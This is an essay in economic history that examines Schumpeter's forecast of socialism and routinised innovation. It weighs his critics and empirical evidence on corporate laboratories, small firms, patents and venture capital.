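Schumpeter thought large firms had to control most of industry before a government could safely take it over. In the US figures he used, corporations with more than $50 million of assets owned 53.3 per cent of the national total, and 46.3 per cent in manufacturing. He thought this was too little. Public opinion was even less ready, since most workers and farmers still could not imagine any alternative to private business.

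Schumpeter expected the change to be largely uneventful in a mature economy. The country would adopt socialism by constitutional amendment. Shareholders would exchange their shares for bonds that paid about the same income but carried no vote. Most managers would keep their jobs, and farmers would carry on much as before. At first, the central board would need to adjust no more than about 5 per cent of total output.

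Schumpeter thought that if socialists took power too early, they would meet resistance from whole classes. They would have to print money to keep the economy going, and would probably rule by terror. He wrote that such a revolution could benefit only the people who organised it.

The economist Duncan Foley, a recent critic discussed by Boettke and colleagues, complains that the calculation debate left out the social relations through which people organise production. Schumpeter did consider them, and concluded that socialism would need strict discipline. He thought workers had obeyed factory owners largely out of a habit their ancestors had learned under feudal lords, and that capitalism was wearing this habit away. Socialist managers could restore it, because a worker they dismissed might have no other employer to go to and because public opinion would be on their side. Schumpeter wrote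 that a strike under socialism "would be mutiny".

His example was the Soviet Union, where trade unions had nearly 17 million members by 1932 but served the government. They accepted a longer working day without extra pay and helped punish slackers. Schumpeter blamed the cruelty of the Soviet system largely on the country's unreadiness for socialism, and thought that a mature economy could use milder methods. But he acknowledged that effective management would mean "dictatorship not of but over the proletariat in the factory". He thought this could be compatible with free elections, provided politicians left the managers alone.

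Schumpeter thought managers under socialism would need rewards as well as freedom. He wanted to keep most of the existing managers, since he believed that business had selected unusually able people. He thought honours could replace much of their income if other people respected them, but he also recommended higher pay for exceptional work.

Schumpeter assumed that socialism would win the moral support that capitalism had lost, but people used to questioning owners might question officials too. He hoped that workers would understand the economy better once private profit no longer obscured it. He also relied on the government to guide the young firmly and on society to restrain hostile intellectuals. These measures might produce obedience, but they would discourage people from challenging established methods, a serious problem if innovation has not become routine.

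### Did he mean it?

Schumpeter was a conservative who detested Roosevelt's policies, and he filled his case for socialism with jokes. He remarked that convinced socialists would prefer socialist bread even if they found mice in it. He suggested that high officials could make do with modest salaries if they also had official residences and the use of yachts, and that a successful manager might enjoy the privilege of wearing a penny stamp on his trousers nearly as much as receiving a million a year. Some readers have concluded that he did not believe his own case.

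Some readers have suspected almost since the book was published that Schumpeter's account of socialism was ironic. Financial History (2011) quotes an early reviewer, the economist Fritz Machlup, who called the book "a humorous-ironic rococo", after the ornate style of the eighteenth century. According to a review from the Cato Institute, McCraw regarded the praise of socialism as ironic and thought Schumpeter was hiding his conservative opinions so that socialists would keep reading. Dalton and Logan call Schumpeter's description of socialism "satirical". In *What is "Schumpeterianism" anyway?* (2018), Piano asks readers to pay more attention to Schumpeter's sarcasm, though mainly to show how little Schumpeter thought of elites. Peter Boettke, Solomon Stein and Virgil Storr devoted an article to the question, *Schumpeter, Socialism, and Irony* (2018).

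Muller (1999), in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Irony*, argues that Schumpeter expected socialism to replace capitalism but to bring few of the advantages socialists imagined and many disadvantages they had not foreseen. Muller says Schumpeter presented his prediction this way in the hope of overcoming intellectuals' dogmatic resistance to capitalism.

*Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* contains good evidence that Schumpeter doubted socialism would work well. He warned that it might fail only partly, and that propaganda could persuade people that it had succeeded. He thought this more likely than an obvious failure. At the end of the 1942 edition, he wrote that the coming socialism was "much more likely to present fascist features" than to fulfil the dreams of orthodox socialists.

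But in these passages Schumpeter was mocking what socialists hoped for, which does not show that he thought planning impossible. He discussed the blueprint as a professional economist would, with a footnote running over two pages on when prices should equal marginal cost. The managers he described also resemble those that actual socialists had wanted. In 1919 he had sat on a German government commission on socialisation, where socialists had the most influence. Its members unanimously rejected letting workers elect their managers and took great care to protect the managers' independence.

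The forecast is even harder to dismiss as a joke. Schumpeter had made similar predictions in plain academic essays since 1918. In the 1946 preface, he wrote that new facts seemed to fully support his diagnoses. Three years later, he took Britain's weak resistance to nationalisation as further confirmation. He then repeated the argument to American economists, who did not need to be tricked into reading a defence of capitalism. McCloskey (2022), in *Schumpeter the incomplete rhetorician*, takes him at his word and summarises his view as socialism "without liberalism".

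Schumpeter probably meant both his forecast of socialism and his blueprint for it seriously, and found the outcome ironic. Socialists would get their central board, but former company managers would run it, pay would remain unequal and strikers would be treated as mutineers. Muller's account of the forecast largely fits this reading, although it implies a lower opinion of socialism's economic prospects than Schumpeter expressed in the blueprint.

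The evidence that could prove Schumpeter wrong depends on how one reads him. If he sincerely believed the socialist blueprint could work, evidence that planned economies cannot innovate would count against him, because he claimed that a mature planned economy could sustain progress. If he was ironic about the blueprint's merits but serious about the forecast, the same evidence would matter less, because people can adopt a system that disappoints them. If he meant the forecast only as a warning to defenders of capitalism, its failure would not show that he had misjudged the future. His prefaces make this the least likely of the three readings.

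## Can innovation be reduced to routine?

Some critics of Schumpeter argue that innovation can never become fully routine, however good a firm's research department is. Their argument is about what people can know before they try something new, so it does not depend on which firms have innovated most so far.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Langlois thinks Schumpeter confused two kinds of knowledge. People acquire one kind by reasoning from facts they already have. An engineer who knows the load on a bridge and the strength of steel can calculate how thick the beams must be. People acquire the other kind by doing things and seeing what happens. It includes the local knowledge Hayek described and skills such as a weaver's feel for when a thread is about to break, which she could not turn into a formula.

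Schumpeter's account of ordinary business relied on practical knowledge. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, he wrote that people act more or less rationally once things have had "time to hammer logic into men". A peasant sells his calf as cunningly as a stockbroker sells shares because peasants have been selling calves for a very long time. Nobody has experience of selling a product that does not exist yet, so the entrepreneur must guess. Schumpeter expected calculation to replace the guess, but Langlois objects that science cannot supply the missing experience.

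Suppose a firm wants to introduce an electric bicycle. Its engineers can calculate the battery's weight and the bicycle's range, but not whether commuters will leave their cars at home or whether repair shops will agree to service it. The firm can ask people, but they have never ridden an electric bicycle, so it has to sell some to find out. Langlois adds that people need practical knowledge even to think of such a product, because they have to notice which existing technologies might go together.

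Langlois illustrates the confusion with an example from Schumpeter's chapters on democracy. Schumpeter observed that people can suffer from bad hygiene for generations without discovering the cause. Until the end of the eighteenth century, doctors did "next to nothing" to isolate patients with measles or smallpox, although the facts now seem to point to infection with "unmistakable clearness". Langlois agrees that experience had failed here and that people needed something like the germ theory of disease. But he suspects that Schumpeter generalised too far from such cases, since science can correct a practical mistake without replacing practical knowledge everywhere else.

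Medical history gives Langlois more support than he claims, because practical knowledge was ahead of science in both quarantine and vaccination. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers from plague areas in 1377, centuries before germ theory. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tested a country belief that people who had caught cowpox were safe from smallpox, and so developed vaccination without knowing what a virus was.

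A disease also differs from a business opportunity. Smallpox spread between people whether or not doctors understood it, so they had a fact to discover. Whether commuters will buy an electric bicycle depends on choices that they and rival firms have not yet made. Langlois compares Schumpeter with Herbert Simon, an economist who studied the limits of human reasoning and often used chess as an example. A chess position has a best move even if no player can find it, so players can get closer to it by calculating better, but an entrepreneur may have no such answer to find.

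Schumpeter could reply that he claimed only that the range of things people can calculate steadily grows. In 1942 he wrote that innovation "is being reduced to routine" and that technological progress was "increasingly" the business of trained specialists. A drug company that can reject most compounds in the laboratory still has to guess about the rest, but it makes fewer guesses than before.

This is a good reply to the charge that he believed the future is fully predictable. But it supports his prediction only if the remaining guesses become fewer or less important, and science creates new guesses as well as removing old ones. Semiconductor research, for example, made many properties of electronic materials calculable, but it also made possible thousands of products that nobody had ever tried to sell. Schumpeter himself argued against Hansen that nobody knows which inventions are still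 to come. If science keeps opening up untried possibilities as it makes more things calculable, entrepreneurs may have as much to do as ever.

Langlois accepts that research is better organised than it was in the nineteenth century. He explains the benefit as Adam Smith might have done. When people specialise, they think of a wider variety of things to try, so innovation speeds up even though each attempt remains uncertain.

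### Who bears the losses?

In *Entrepreneurship, Economic Evolution, and the End of Capitalism*, McCaffrey (2009) argues that Schumpeter's mistake lies in his theory of the entrepreneur. Schumpeter wrote that the entrepreneur "is never the risk bearer", because the lender loses the money if a venture fails. McCaffrey follows Ludwig von Mises, who regarded every action as a speculation about the future. In this tradition, entrepreneurs risk losing their own resources.

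McCaffrey argues that by taking this risk away from the entrepreneur, Schumpeter ended up with a theory of success. It largely leaves out people who build the wrong thing and go bankrupt, although bankruptcy frees labour and materials for better uses.

Suppose ten bakers each install a different new oven. Nine of the ovens burn the bread, and their owners go out of business. Someone who studied only the tenth baker might think that a competent engineer could have picked her oven in advance, and that an office of engineers could keep picking good ovens forever.

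McCaffrey concludes that routine progress would require "constant accuracy in entrepreneurial forecasting", which nobody can achieve. He quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, who pointed out that nobody knows who will invent what, or when. McCaffrey adds that a research team succeeds only if its product works and customers are willing to pay more for it than it costs to make.

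Schumpeter did not overlook failure as completely as this suggests. In his theory, the bank bears the loss when a venture fails. Elsewhere in the 1942 book, he observed that a few business people win enormous prizes while most who pursue them earn little or lose money. But he did not explain how a bank can tell a good plan from a bad one. A firm with a research department has the same difficulty, because somebody must decide which projects to fund.

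McCaffrey sets too high a standard when he requires a routine to be constantly accurate. An insurance company cannot tell which houses will burn down this year, but it knows roughly how many will, and its clerks can do the remaining work routinely. Schumpeter's case is stronger if companies can likewise predict roughly how many research projects will succeed without knowing which ones.

### A hundred projects

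Suppose a firm starts 100 projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success regardless of how the others turn out. On average, 10 will succeed. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The firm will get between 7 and 13 successes about three times in four, and it will almost never get none.

If each project costs 1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in 15 million, a founder with a single project will probably lose her money. A firm with 100 such projects spends 100 million and gets back 150 million on average. It makes a loss only when six or fewer succeed, which happens about 12 per cent of the time. Its managers can budget around these figures even though they cannot forecast the result of any one project.

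The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption about the 100 projects | Average number of successes | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 10 per cent chance each | 10 | 3 |
| Independent, but the true chance is 5 per cent | 5 | 2 |
| 10 per cent chance each, slightly linked (correlation of 0.1) | 10 | 10 |
| All depend on one idea, which has a 10 per cent chance of working | 10 | 30 (either all succeed or none do) |

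In the second row, the firm gets back an average of 75 million on its 100 million, so a mistake about the odds turns a good business into a bad one. Langlois (2005), in *The Entrepreneurial Theory of the Firm*, explains why such mistakes are hard to avoid, using a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Someone who tosses a coin knows the possible results, though not which will occur, while someone who introduces a new kind of product may not even know what could happen. A firm can estimate its odds from past projects if the new ones resemble them, but the more original a project is, the less useful past projects are for estimating its odds.

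Linked failures do even more damage. Projects may fail together because they rely on the same scientific theory, need the same customers or run into the same recession. A correlation of 0 means that two projects are unrelated, and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Even at 0.1, the typical variation in the number of successes is about as large as the average. A bigger portfolio would not solve the problem. With 10,000 independent projects, the firm could expect 1,000 successes, give or take 30, but a correlation of 0.1 would raise that margin to about 950.

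The number of successes may also matter less than their size. If each project has a 1 per cent chance of producing a highly valuable product, a firm with 100 independent projects has a 37 per cent chance of getting none.

The calculation also assumes that somebody has already drawn up the list of projects. A maker of mechanical calculators could get its ten successes every year by improving gears and keys and still lose its market to electronic calculators.

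The firm's owners cannot easily hire someone to make this choice and then judge how well they made it. If only six projects succeed, the research director may have been unlucky or chosen badly. Langlois points out that people who sell their judgement can always pass off poor judgement as bad luck. He concludes that it usually makes sense for the person with the judgement to own the business, hire the others and take whatever profit or loss remains.

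Predictable returns across a portfolio of companies would not make entrepreneurs obsolete. An investment fund can put money into 100 new companies and expect about ten to succeed, but each company still has a founder struggling to win over customers and lenders. Spreading the money makes the fund's income more predictable without making the founders' work routine. For entrepreneurs to become unnecessary, as Schumpeter predicted, salaried teams would also have to be able to do that work.

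### Routines for searching

Erdélyi and Whitley see a contradiction in the idea of routine innovation. Schumpeter defined entrepreneurs by their ability to break with routine, so a routine for innovation would be a routine for breaking routines. They argue that a firm that turns novelty into a repeated activity ends up with just another routine.

In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) suggest that innovation can follow a routine even when its results are unpredictable. They use "routine" for any regular way in which a firm does things, from ordering supplies to hiring staff. Firms can also have routines for changing their other routines. For example, a paint company might spend 4 per cent of its revenue on research every year. Whenever a paint loses customers, the company's chemists test 20 variations on the formula, without knowing what they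 will find, and the company adopts any that covers better at the same cost.

Nelson and Winter compare this search to genetic mutation, because chance affects which changes turn up and competition then affects which ones last. In one of their models, a firm that spends twice as much on research has twice the chance of finding a new method, but the method may be worse than the one the firm already uses. Erdélyi and Whitley's contradiction therefore disappears, because the search is routine even though the discovery is not.

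However, this is less than Schumpeter claimed. He described specialists who "turn out what is required and make it work in predictable ways", whereas for the paint company's chemists only the search for improvements is routine. Their rule also keeps them close to what the company already makes, so it will never lead them to plastic window frames that need no paint. Erdélyi and Whitley report a similar argument from Langlois's later work, that large firms tend to make full use of the resources they have, and that an established firm can be entrepreneurial only if it is willing "creatively to destroy its own memory".

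Someone at the paint company who proposed plastic frames would have to persuade colleagues whose jobs depend on paint, and might fail even with colleagues who had nothing to lose. Langlois cites the economist Morris Silver's observation that people with a really new idea need not worry much that others will steal it, because few are likely to believe it. Even people who like novelty, as Schumpeter thought most now did, can doubt that a particular novelty will work, so someone has to persuade them.

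An organisation can sometimes act as an entrepreneur. In a 1949 essay, Schumpeter said that the US Department of Agriculture had done so when it promoted new farming methods. But the entrepreneur's work was still necessary, even though a government department was doing it.

Nelson and Winter's theory also raises a problem for Schumpeter's prediction that entrepreneurial profit would disappear. In their account, much of what a firm knows is practical skill that its staff cannot fully explain and other firms find hard to copy. A rival may hire equally qualified chemists and still get worse results. Profit disappears only if other teams can do the same work for about the same cost. If good search routines are hard to copy, the owners of the best laboratories can keep earning more than their costs for a long time.

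If innovation continues to depend on practical knowledge, a country would lose more by adopting socialism than Schumpeter thought. Langlois argues that putting industry under a central bureaucracy would take away much of the country's ability to innovate. Voters would feel the loss, which would probably slow the move to socialism or change its form, though he does not say the loss would necessarily prevent the move.

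### Innovating to survive

The American economist William Baumol believed that large firms had indeed made much innovation routine, but he thought this strengthened capitalism. Baumol (2002), in *The Free-Market Innovation Machine*, describes industries such as computers and pharmaceuticals, in which a few large firms compete mainly through new products. He compares their research spending to an arms race. If two firms each earn 20 million a year before research costs and spend 5 million on research, a firm that stops saves 5 million but may soon lose its 20 million to the other. This risk keeps both firms spending, even if salaried committees run them.

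These firms cannot risk waiting for an independent inventor, so they set research budgets in advance and often decide what their laboratories should try to invent. Their managers treat research as an investment like a new factory or an advertising campaign. Baumol acknowledges that the results of research are harder to predict, but he considers this only a difference of degree. Knight's distinction suggests that Baumol is too confident about the most original projects, because managers cannot compare risks when they don't know what the possibilities are.

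Baumol's *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Growth* (2002) suggests that independent entrepreneurs will go on supplying most of the revolutionary ideas, while large firms make them more powerful, more reliable and easier to use. His *Entrepreneurship and Innovation* gives the example of the Wright brothers' aircraft, which large companies gradually developed into the Boeing 777. Studies find that inventors and innovative entrepreneurs earn poor returns on average, so a large firm may find it cheaper to buy a radical idea from them than to develop its own. Baumol offers this as a reason why the division of labour might last, but he admits that the evidence for the division is ambiguous.

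If Baumol is right about who does what, much of the work that has become routine consists of small improvements, which Schumpeter did not count as innovation. But they can add up to a great deal. The first computers were so weak and expensive that later improvements account for nearly all the computing power people use today. An economy could therefore get much of its growth from routine research while still depending on entrepreneurs for innovation in Schumpeter's sense.

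Schumpeter next argued that routine innovation would eliminate profit and ruin the owners. Baumol's later model shows how firms could carry on without economic profit, which is the income left after covering all costs, including an ordinary return to investors. Suppose a drug company needs 10 million a year to pay for research and the capital invested in it. Each dose costs 1 to make. Hospitals will buy a million doses at up to 9 each, and clinics another million at up to 3.

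If the company charges everyone 3, it has 4 million left after production costs. If it charges everyone 9, it loses the clinics and has 8 million left. If it charges hospitals 9 and clinics 3, it has 10 million left, just enough to stay in business. Baumol argues that competition can force firms to charge different customers different prices, because they could not otherwise pay for the research they need to survive. The company earns no surplus, but its investors still receive an income. Schumpeter's argument for zero interest does not rule out that income, because Baumol's firms keep the economy growing.

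Schumpeter also assumed that a ministry could run research teams as well as competing companies could. Baumol's *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Growth* suggests otherwise, arguing that the Soviet Union had plenty of inventions but put too few of them to use. A factory manager's reward depended on meeting the year's production target. If he stopped the machines to install a better process, he might miss the target, and if the process worked, the planners would probably set a higher one the next year. Planners could write better bonus rules, but they would still need some substitute for the fear of losing customers to a rival.

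On Baumol's account, innovation could become routine inside large firms, as Schumpeter predicted, without capitalism giving way to socialism. Private ownership would still be necessary because the firms would keep up the routine only as long as they had rivals.

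## Did large firms take over innovation?

If Schumpeter was right, large firms should have taken over a growing share of innovation. Economists have looked for this in patents, lists of famous inventions, counts of new products and records of where inventors work. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

The people who invent a product may not be the ones who bring it to market or own it. Two young musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film, but Kodak took up their ideas, began selling the film in 1935 and owned it. Similarly, a university chemist may discover a drug, a new company may take it through clinical trials, and a large company may then buy the new company.

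Schumpeter's thesis is about the people who bring innovations to market. Most of the data come from patents, which record who invented something and often who first owned it, so they test the thesis only indirectly. Even a count of new products cannot settle it, because Schumpeter's entrepreneurs can also work inside large companies. He may be right if large firms bring most innovations to market, though researchers would still have to check whether the work had become routine, and evidence that small firms keep bringing many to market counts against him.

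### The first corporate laboratories

General Electric opened a research laboratory in 1900, and many other large American companies built their own during the 1920s. Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal (2011), in *The Reorganization of Inventive Activity in the United States*, tested how far these companies had displaced other inventors. They took random samples of patents from four periods and looked up who owned each patent when the Patent Office issued it. The table gives percentages of all the patents in each sample:

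| Owner when the patent was issued | 1870–71 | 1890–91 | 1910–11 | 1928–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor | 83.9 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 43.9 |
| Another individual | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.0 | 7.2 |
| Company with assets of at least $10 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 20.5 |
| Smaller company listed in financial directories | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Other company, usually small | 2.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 22.1 |

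Large companies' share of patents grew sixfold in less than twenty years, as Schumpeter would have expected. But companies too small or obscure for the financial directories also gained, and in 1928–29 they still received slightly more patents than the large ones. Individuals owned 51 per cent of patents. Nicholas (2010) similarly found in *The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930* that independent inventors accounted for over half of American patents by 1930, more than three times as many as firms with research departments.

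Some inventors were also trying to build a business. The share of patents that went to a company that the inventor owned or helped to run, or that bore his name, rose from 4 per cent in 1910–11 to 9 per cent in 1928–29. These inventors are closer to Schumpeter's entrepreneurs than someone who patents a device and sells it. They became more common while the large laboratories were growing.

Later citations give no sign that the big laboratories did more lasting work, though citations after half a century are a crude measure. Lamoreaux and colleagues found that, between 1975 and 2002, inventors cited 25 per cent of the 1928–29 patents from large companies with laboratories, 32 per cent of those from the small companies outside the directories, and 36 per cent of those that inventors had kept for themselves. The laboratories did concentrate on newer fields. Chemicals, electrical goods, computing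 and medicine accounted for 46 per cent of their patents, compared with 24 per cent of all patents.

Nicholas's earlier article, *Why Schumpeter was Right* (2003), used a similar measure to defend large firms. Patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited 21 per cent of those that the American industrial firms in his study had received between 1920 and 1928. He concluded that firms with strong market positions had innovated impressively, even though some abused their power. The figure suggests that market power had not made these firms lazy, but it doesn't show that they did better than anyone else. The figures for independent inventors in 1928–29 suggest that they did not, although the samples differ too much for an exact comparison.

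The change also depended on where inventors lived. In the Middle Atlantic states (including New York and Pennsylvania), large companies received 32.5 per cent of patents in 1928–29 and the small unlisted companies 19.5 per cent. Around the Great Lakes, the large companies received 19.7 per cent and the small ones 27.5 per cent. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Decline of the Independent Inventor*, found the same regional division in the careers of highly productive inventors, who became more likely over time to attach themselves to one firm. In the Northeast this usually meant a job in a large company, while inventors in the Midwest were more likely to become partners or directors in firms that carried their names. Invention was becoming too expensive for most people to do alone, but inventors could raise the money without becoming employees.

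Large companies did take a clearer lead after 1930. Lamoreaux and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Great Depression. Small companies in the Midwest had relied on local investors and on regional stock exchanges such as Cleveland's, and the slump hurt these investors more than the giant firms of the East. If that is correct, the large companies pulled ahead because their rivals lost funding rather than because their own laboratories were better at inventing. Schumpeter had formed his view long before the Depression, but it must have looked more convincing to readers of his book in 1942.

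### Sixty inventions

The economist John Jewkes, whose criticism Schumpeter had answered in the 1949 preface, later worked with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman to trace the origins of about sixty important twentieth-century inventions, from air conditioning to xerography. He summarised the results in an article that the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted as *The Sources of Invention* (1958).

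More than half of the inventions came from individuals. Jewkes counted as individuals both people who worked for themselves, often with little money, and people in institutions such as universities that left them free to choose their work. The jet engine came from men outside the aircraft-engine companies, and a watch repairer invented the self-winding wristwatch. Enthusiasts developed the helicopter while all but one of the large aircraft manufacturers took little interest.

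Large firms produced some outstanding inventions, including nylon at DuPont and the transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories. But their laboratories did not usually work as Schumpeter described, with specialists turning out what was required. Imperial Chemical Industries discovered polyethylene by accident, and General Motors discovered the Freon refrigerants with a good deal of luck. Jewkes thought the transistor came closer than most inventions to being the planned result of directed research.

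Jewkes and his colleagues chose the inventions themselves, and a different list might have given large firms a larger share. A single total for half a century also cannot show whether individuals were becoming less important. A historian's paper, *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D*, suggests that they were, describing independent inventors as overshadowed after 1950 and prominent again only around 2000.

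More importantly, Jewkes deliberately left out the development of inventions into products. The inventors of the mechanical cotton picker developed their machines far enough for large firms to buy or license the patents. A wealthy engineer devised the first successful method of catalytic cracking, which produces petrol from heavy oil, and sold it to the oil companies for development. These cases show that big laboratories had not taken over invention, but large firms still did much of the innovating.

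Xerography is stronger evidence against Schumpeter. Chester Carlson, who worked in a patent department, invented the process in 1938 and offered it to many large companies, which turned him down. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper, took it on in the 1940s and spent more than a decade turning it into an office copier. Haloid was innovating in Schumpeter's sense, and it faced the kind of disbelief he thought was disappearing. It grew into a giant company, Xerox, whose research centre developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s. Xerox had little commercial success with this work, and Apple and others brought the ideas to a mass market. Langlois concludes that corporate laboratories have supplied many important ideas but only a few innovations.

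### Galbraith's committees

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1967) ignored these doubts in his bestseller *The New Industrial State*. He declared that the entrepreneur, whom Schumpeter had described as obsolescent, "no longer exists as an individual person in the mature industrial enterprise".

In Galbraith's account, modern products take years to develop, so companies have to plan how to secure materials, set prices and persuade customers to buy. This requires many kinds of specialist. No single person knows enough to decide, so groups decide by pooling what their members know. A chief executive cannot safely overrule them, because he would need another group with the same knowledge to tell him they were wrong. Galbraith called everyone who contributes to these decisions the *technostructure*. The New Republic's *Government and the Corporations*, a review of his book, notes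 that he applied this account to about 500 giant corporations, which he considered the basic planning units of Western economies. He accepted that entrepreneurs survived in smaller firms and in large ones that were still maturing.

He illustrated the process with an imaginary toaster that prints a message on each slice. The idea would probably come from employees whose job is to think of new products. Engineers would work out whether the machine could print on toast and at what cost, and market researchers would estimate how many people would buy it. Nobody senior would overrule either group if it reported that the plan would fail, and nobody would dare to reject the plan if both groups approved.

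Like Hayek, Galbraith recognised that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, but he thought committees could collect enough of it to plan. They probably can for questions such as how to build a heating element. But whether customers will buy a new product, such as a toaster that prints on toast, is still a guess, and pooling several people's guesses does not produce knowledge. A company that always followed unfavourable reports would miss every product that experts wrongly expected to fail, as the large companies missed the copier. The entrepreneur is still needed as the person willing to go ahead against the experts' advice.

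Other economists attacked Galbraith for lack of evidence. Milton Friedman argued that Galbraith's claims failed when economists tested them, and cited Jewkes among others. Galbraith eventually gave up much of the theory. In *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, a review of Galbraith's latest book, the historian Robert Skidelsky (1996) noticed that Galbraith no longer used the word "technostructure". Galbraith now accepted that international competition and new technology had overcome monopoly power, and that even the largest firm could go bankrupt.

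### New products from small firms

In the 1980s economists began to count new products directly, which comes closer to what Schumpeter meant by innovation. Keith Edwards and Theodore Gordon (1984) looked at 8,074 innovations that reached the American market in 1982 across 362 industries. Small firms had introduced 2.4 times as many innovations per employee as large firms.

A higher rate of innovation per employee does not mean that small firms introduced most of the new products. Suppose that the large firms in an industry employ 70,000 people and introduce one innovation per 1,000 employees, for a total of 70. If the small firms employ 30,000 people and introduce 2.4 per 1,000, their total is 72, so the two groups contribute about equally. But if giant firms had made entrepreneurs unnecessary, small firms should have contributed far less than half.

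Acs and Audretsch (1988), in *Innovation in Large and Small Firms*, counted innovations directly to study what makes an industry innovative. Industries produced fewer innovations when a few companies controlled most of their sales, and more when they spent more on research, employed more skilled workers, or when large firms made up a bigger part of the industry. This last result seems to favour Schumpeter, but Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969), in *Research in the Industrial Corporation*, had already warned against reading such results too simply, because in an industry with a few large firms and several small ones, the small firms may introduce innovations that the large firms then adopt.

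The advantage of size also varies by industry. In *Innovation, Market Structure, and Firm Size* (1987), Acs and Audretsch found that large firms did relatively better in industries that need a lot of capital and have few competitors, while small firms did relatively better in highly innovative industries with many skilled workers. Schumpeter's prediction therefore fits industries like steel, where a new company needs a lot of capital to start, better than industries like software, where it needs only a few computers.

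Advocates on each side have used figures that need careful interpretation. The US government's Office of Advocacy reports in *Small Business Innovation Spurs Economic Growth* that small "patenting firms" produce 13 times as many patents per employee as large ones, and that their patents are twice as likely to be among the most cited 1 per cent. But a small firm with many patents usually specialises in research. A carmaker's headcount includes everyone on the assembly line, so it will have fewer patents per employee even if its researchers are just as inventive.

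On the other side, *Large firms actually are good innovation too* (2016), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, relies on work by Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger with data from 2008 to 2011. They estimated that a firm with 10 per cent more employees does 7.2 per cent more research, and that a firm with 10 per cent more revenue gets 0.14 per cent more from each dollar of research. Large firms therefore do more research in total, but less per employee. By this estimate, doubling a firm's revenue would make its research only about 1 per cent more productive. That is enough to reject the idea that large firms are hopeless at research, but the advantage is far too small to drive small firms out.

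### Venture capital

Schumpeter thought new entrepreneurs needed bankers willing to lend to them based on a plan. Venture capital funds now fill much of this role, though they buy part of the company instead of lending to it. Because these funds mostly back young firms, economists can compare the results of venture funding with those of ordinary corporate research.

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, studied patents in 20 American industries over three decades. They estimated that venture capital may have accounted for 8 per cent of industrial innovations from 1983 to 1992, although it averaged less than 3 per cent of research and development spending. On these figures, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as much innovation as a dollar of corporate research.

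Investors look for industries that are already promising. If a discovery in biology leads to many patents and also attracts investors, their money may seem to have caused patents that would have appeared anyway. Kortum and Lerner dealt with this problem by using a 1979 change in American rules that let pension funds put large sums into venture capital. The money increased for a reason unrelated to new discoveries, and patenting still rose where venture capital did. Their estimate is still uncertain. An earlier version, which the National Bureau of Economic Research described in *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation*, put the share at 15 per cent.

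Venture capital has since become much larger. An American Interest article about Schumpeter puts it at about $100 billion a year at the peak of the technology boom in 2000, though only a small part went to risky new technology firms. PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association counted about $209 billion in 2024. That is equal to more than a quarter of the roughly $720 billion that American businesses spent on research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Foundation. Much of the recent venture capital has gone to a few artificial intelligence companies, and start-ups spend some of it on marketing and offices. Still, investors are betting on founders, who by Schumpeter's account should have been fading away.

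### The retreat of corporate science

While venture capital grew, many large companies cut back the laboratories that Schumpeter had expected to take over innovation. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh, describes the change. In the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology combined. In 2016 DuPont closed its central laboratory as a separate unit. Research's share of American business spending on research and development fell from about 30 per cent in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. The rest went on development, the work of turning existing knowledge into products.

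Universities and small firms now do more of the early work, and large companies do more of the later work. Arora and his colleagues doubt this is an improvement. The old corporate laboratories brought physicists, chemists and engineers together to work on large practical problems, which a university department or start-up can rarely do. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), a study of almost all American patents from 1856 to 1945, cites their suggestion that the rise and fall of these laboratories partly explains why labour productivity grew faster between 1920 and 1970 and more slowly afterwards.

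If they are right, Schumpeter had good reason to admire corporate research, but he was wrong to think it would keep expanding until it had replaced all other innovators. Managers found that much of the benefit from basic research went to other firms, and that they could often buy a start-up instead. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, for example, but its parent company licensed it widely, and other firms used it to make portable radios.

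In *The Dynamics of Industrial Capitalism* (2007; reviewed by the economist Arthur Diamond, 2009), Langlois describes the rise and retreat of large firms. Before about 1880, most production was small and local, and markets coordinated it. As national markets grew, large corporations gained an advantage by managing many stages of production themselves. Since about 1990, computers and better communications have made it easier for separate firms to work together, so the advantage has moved back towards smaller firms. On this view, Schumpeter mistook the period of large corporations for the final form of capitalism.

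Langlois's main example is the Swiss watch industry, which the entrepreneur Nicolas Hayek rescued by reorganising it. The case shows that an industry in trouble may need an entrepreneur. It does not show that small firms are winning, because part of the reorganisation was a merger of the two biggest watch groups. Diamond finds Langlois's general account plausible but wanted more evidence. He also thinks Langlois treats entrepreneurs too much as people who respond to outside changes, when the most ambitious ones often pursue a vision of their own.

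### Fewer new firms

Some American trends since 1980 look much more like what Schumpeter predicted. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda calculated in 2014 that new firms' share of all firms fell from about 12 per cent a year in the late 1980s to 10.6 per cent shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, and then to below 8 per cent.

However, most new firms are not innovators. Someone who opens an ordinary hairdresser's is not an entrepreneur in Schumpeter's sense, and the figure can fall just because fewer people open one. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin attribute about two-thirds of the long decline to slower growth in the number of workers, which has nothing to do with research becoming routine. When the workforce grows slowly, existing firms can employ most of the new workers, leaving less room for new firms.

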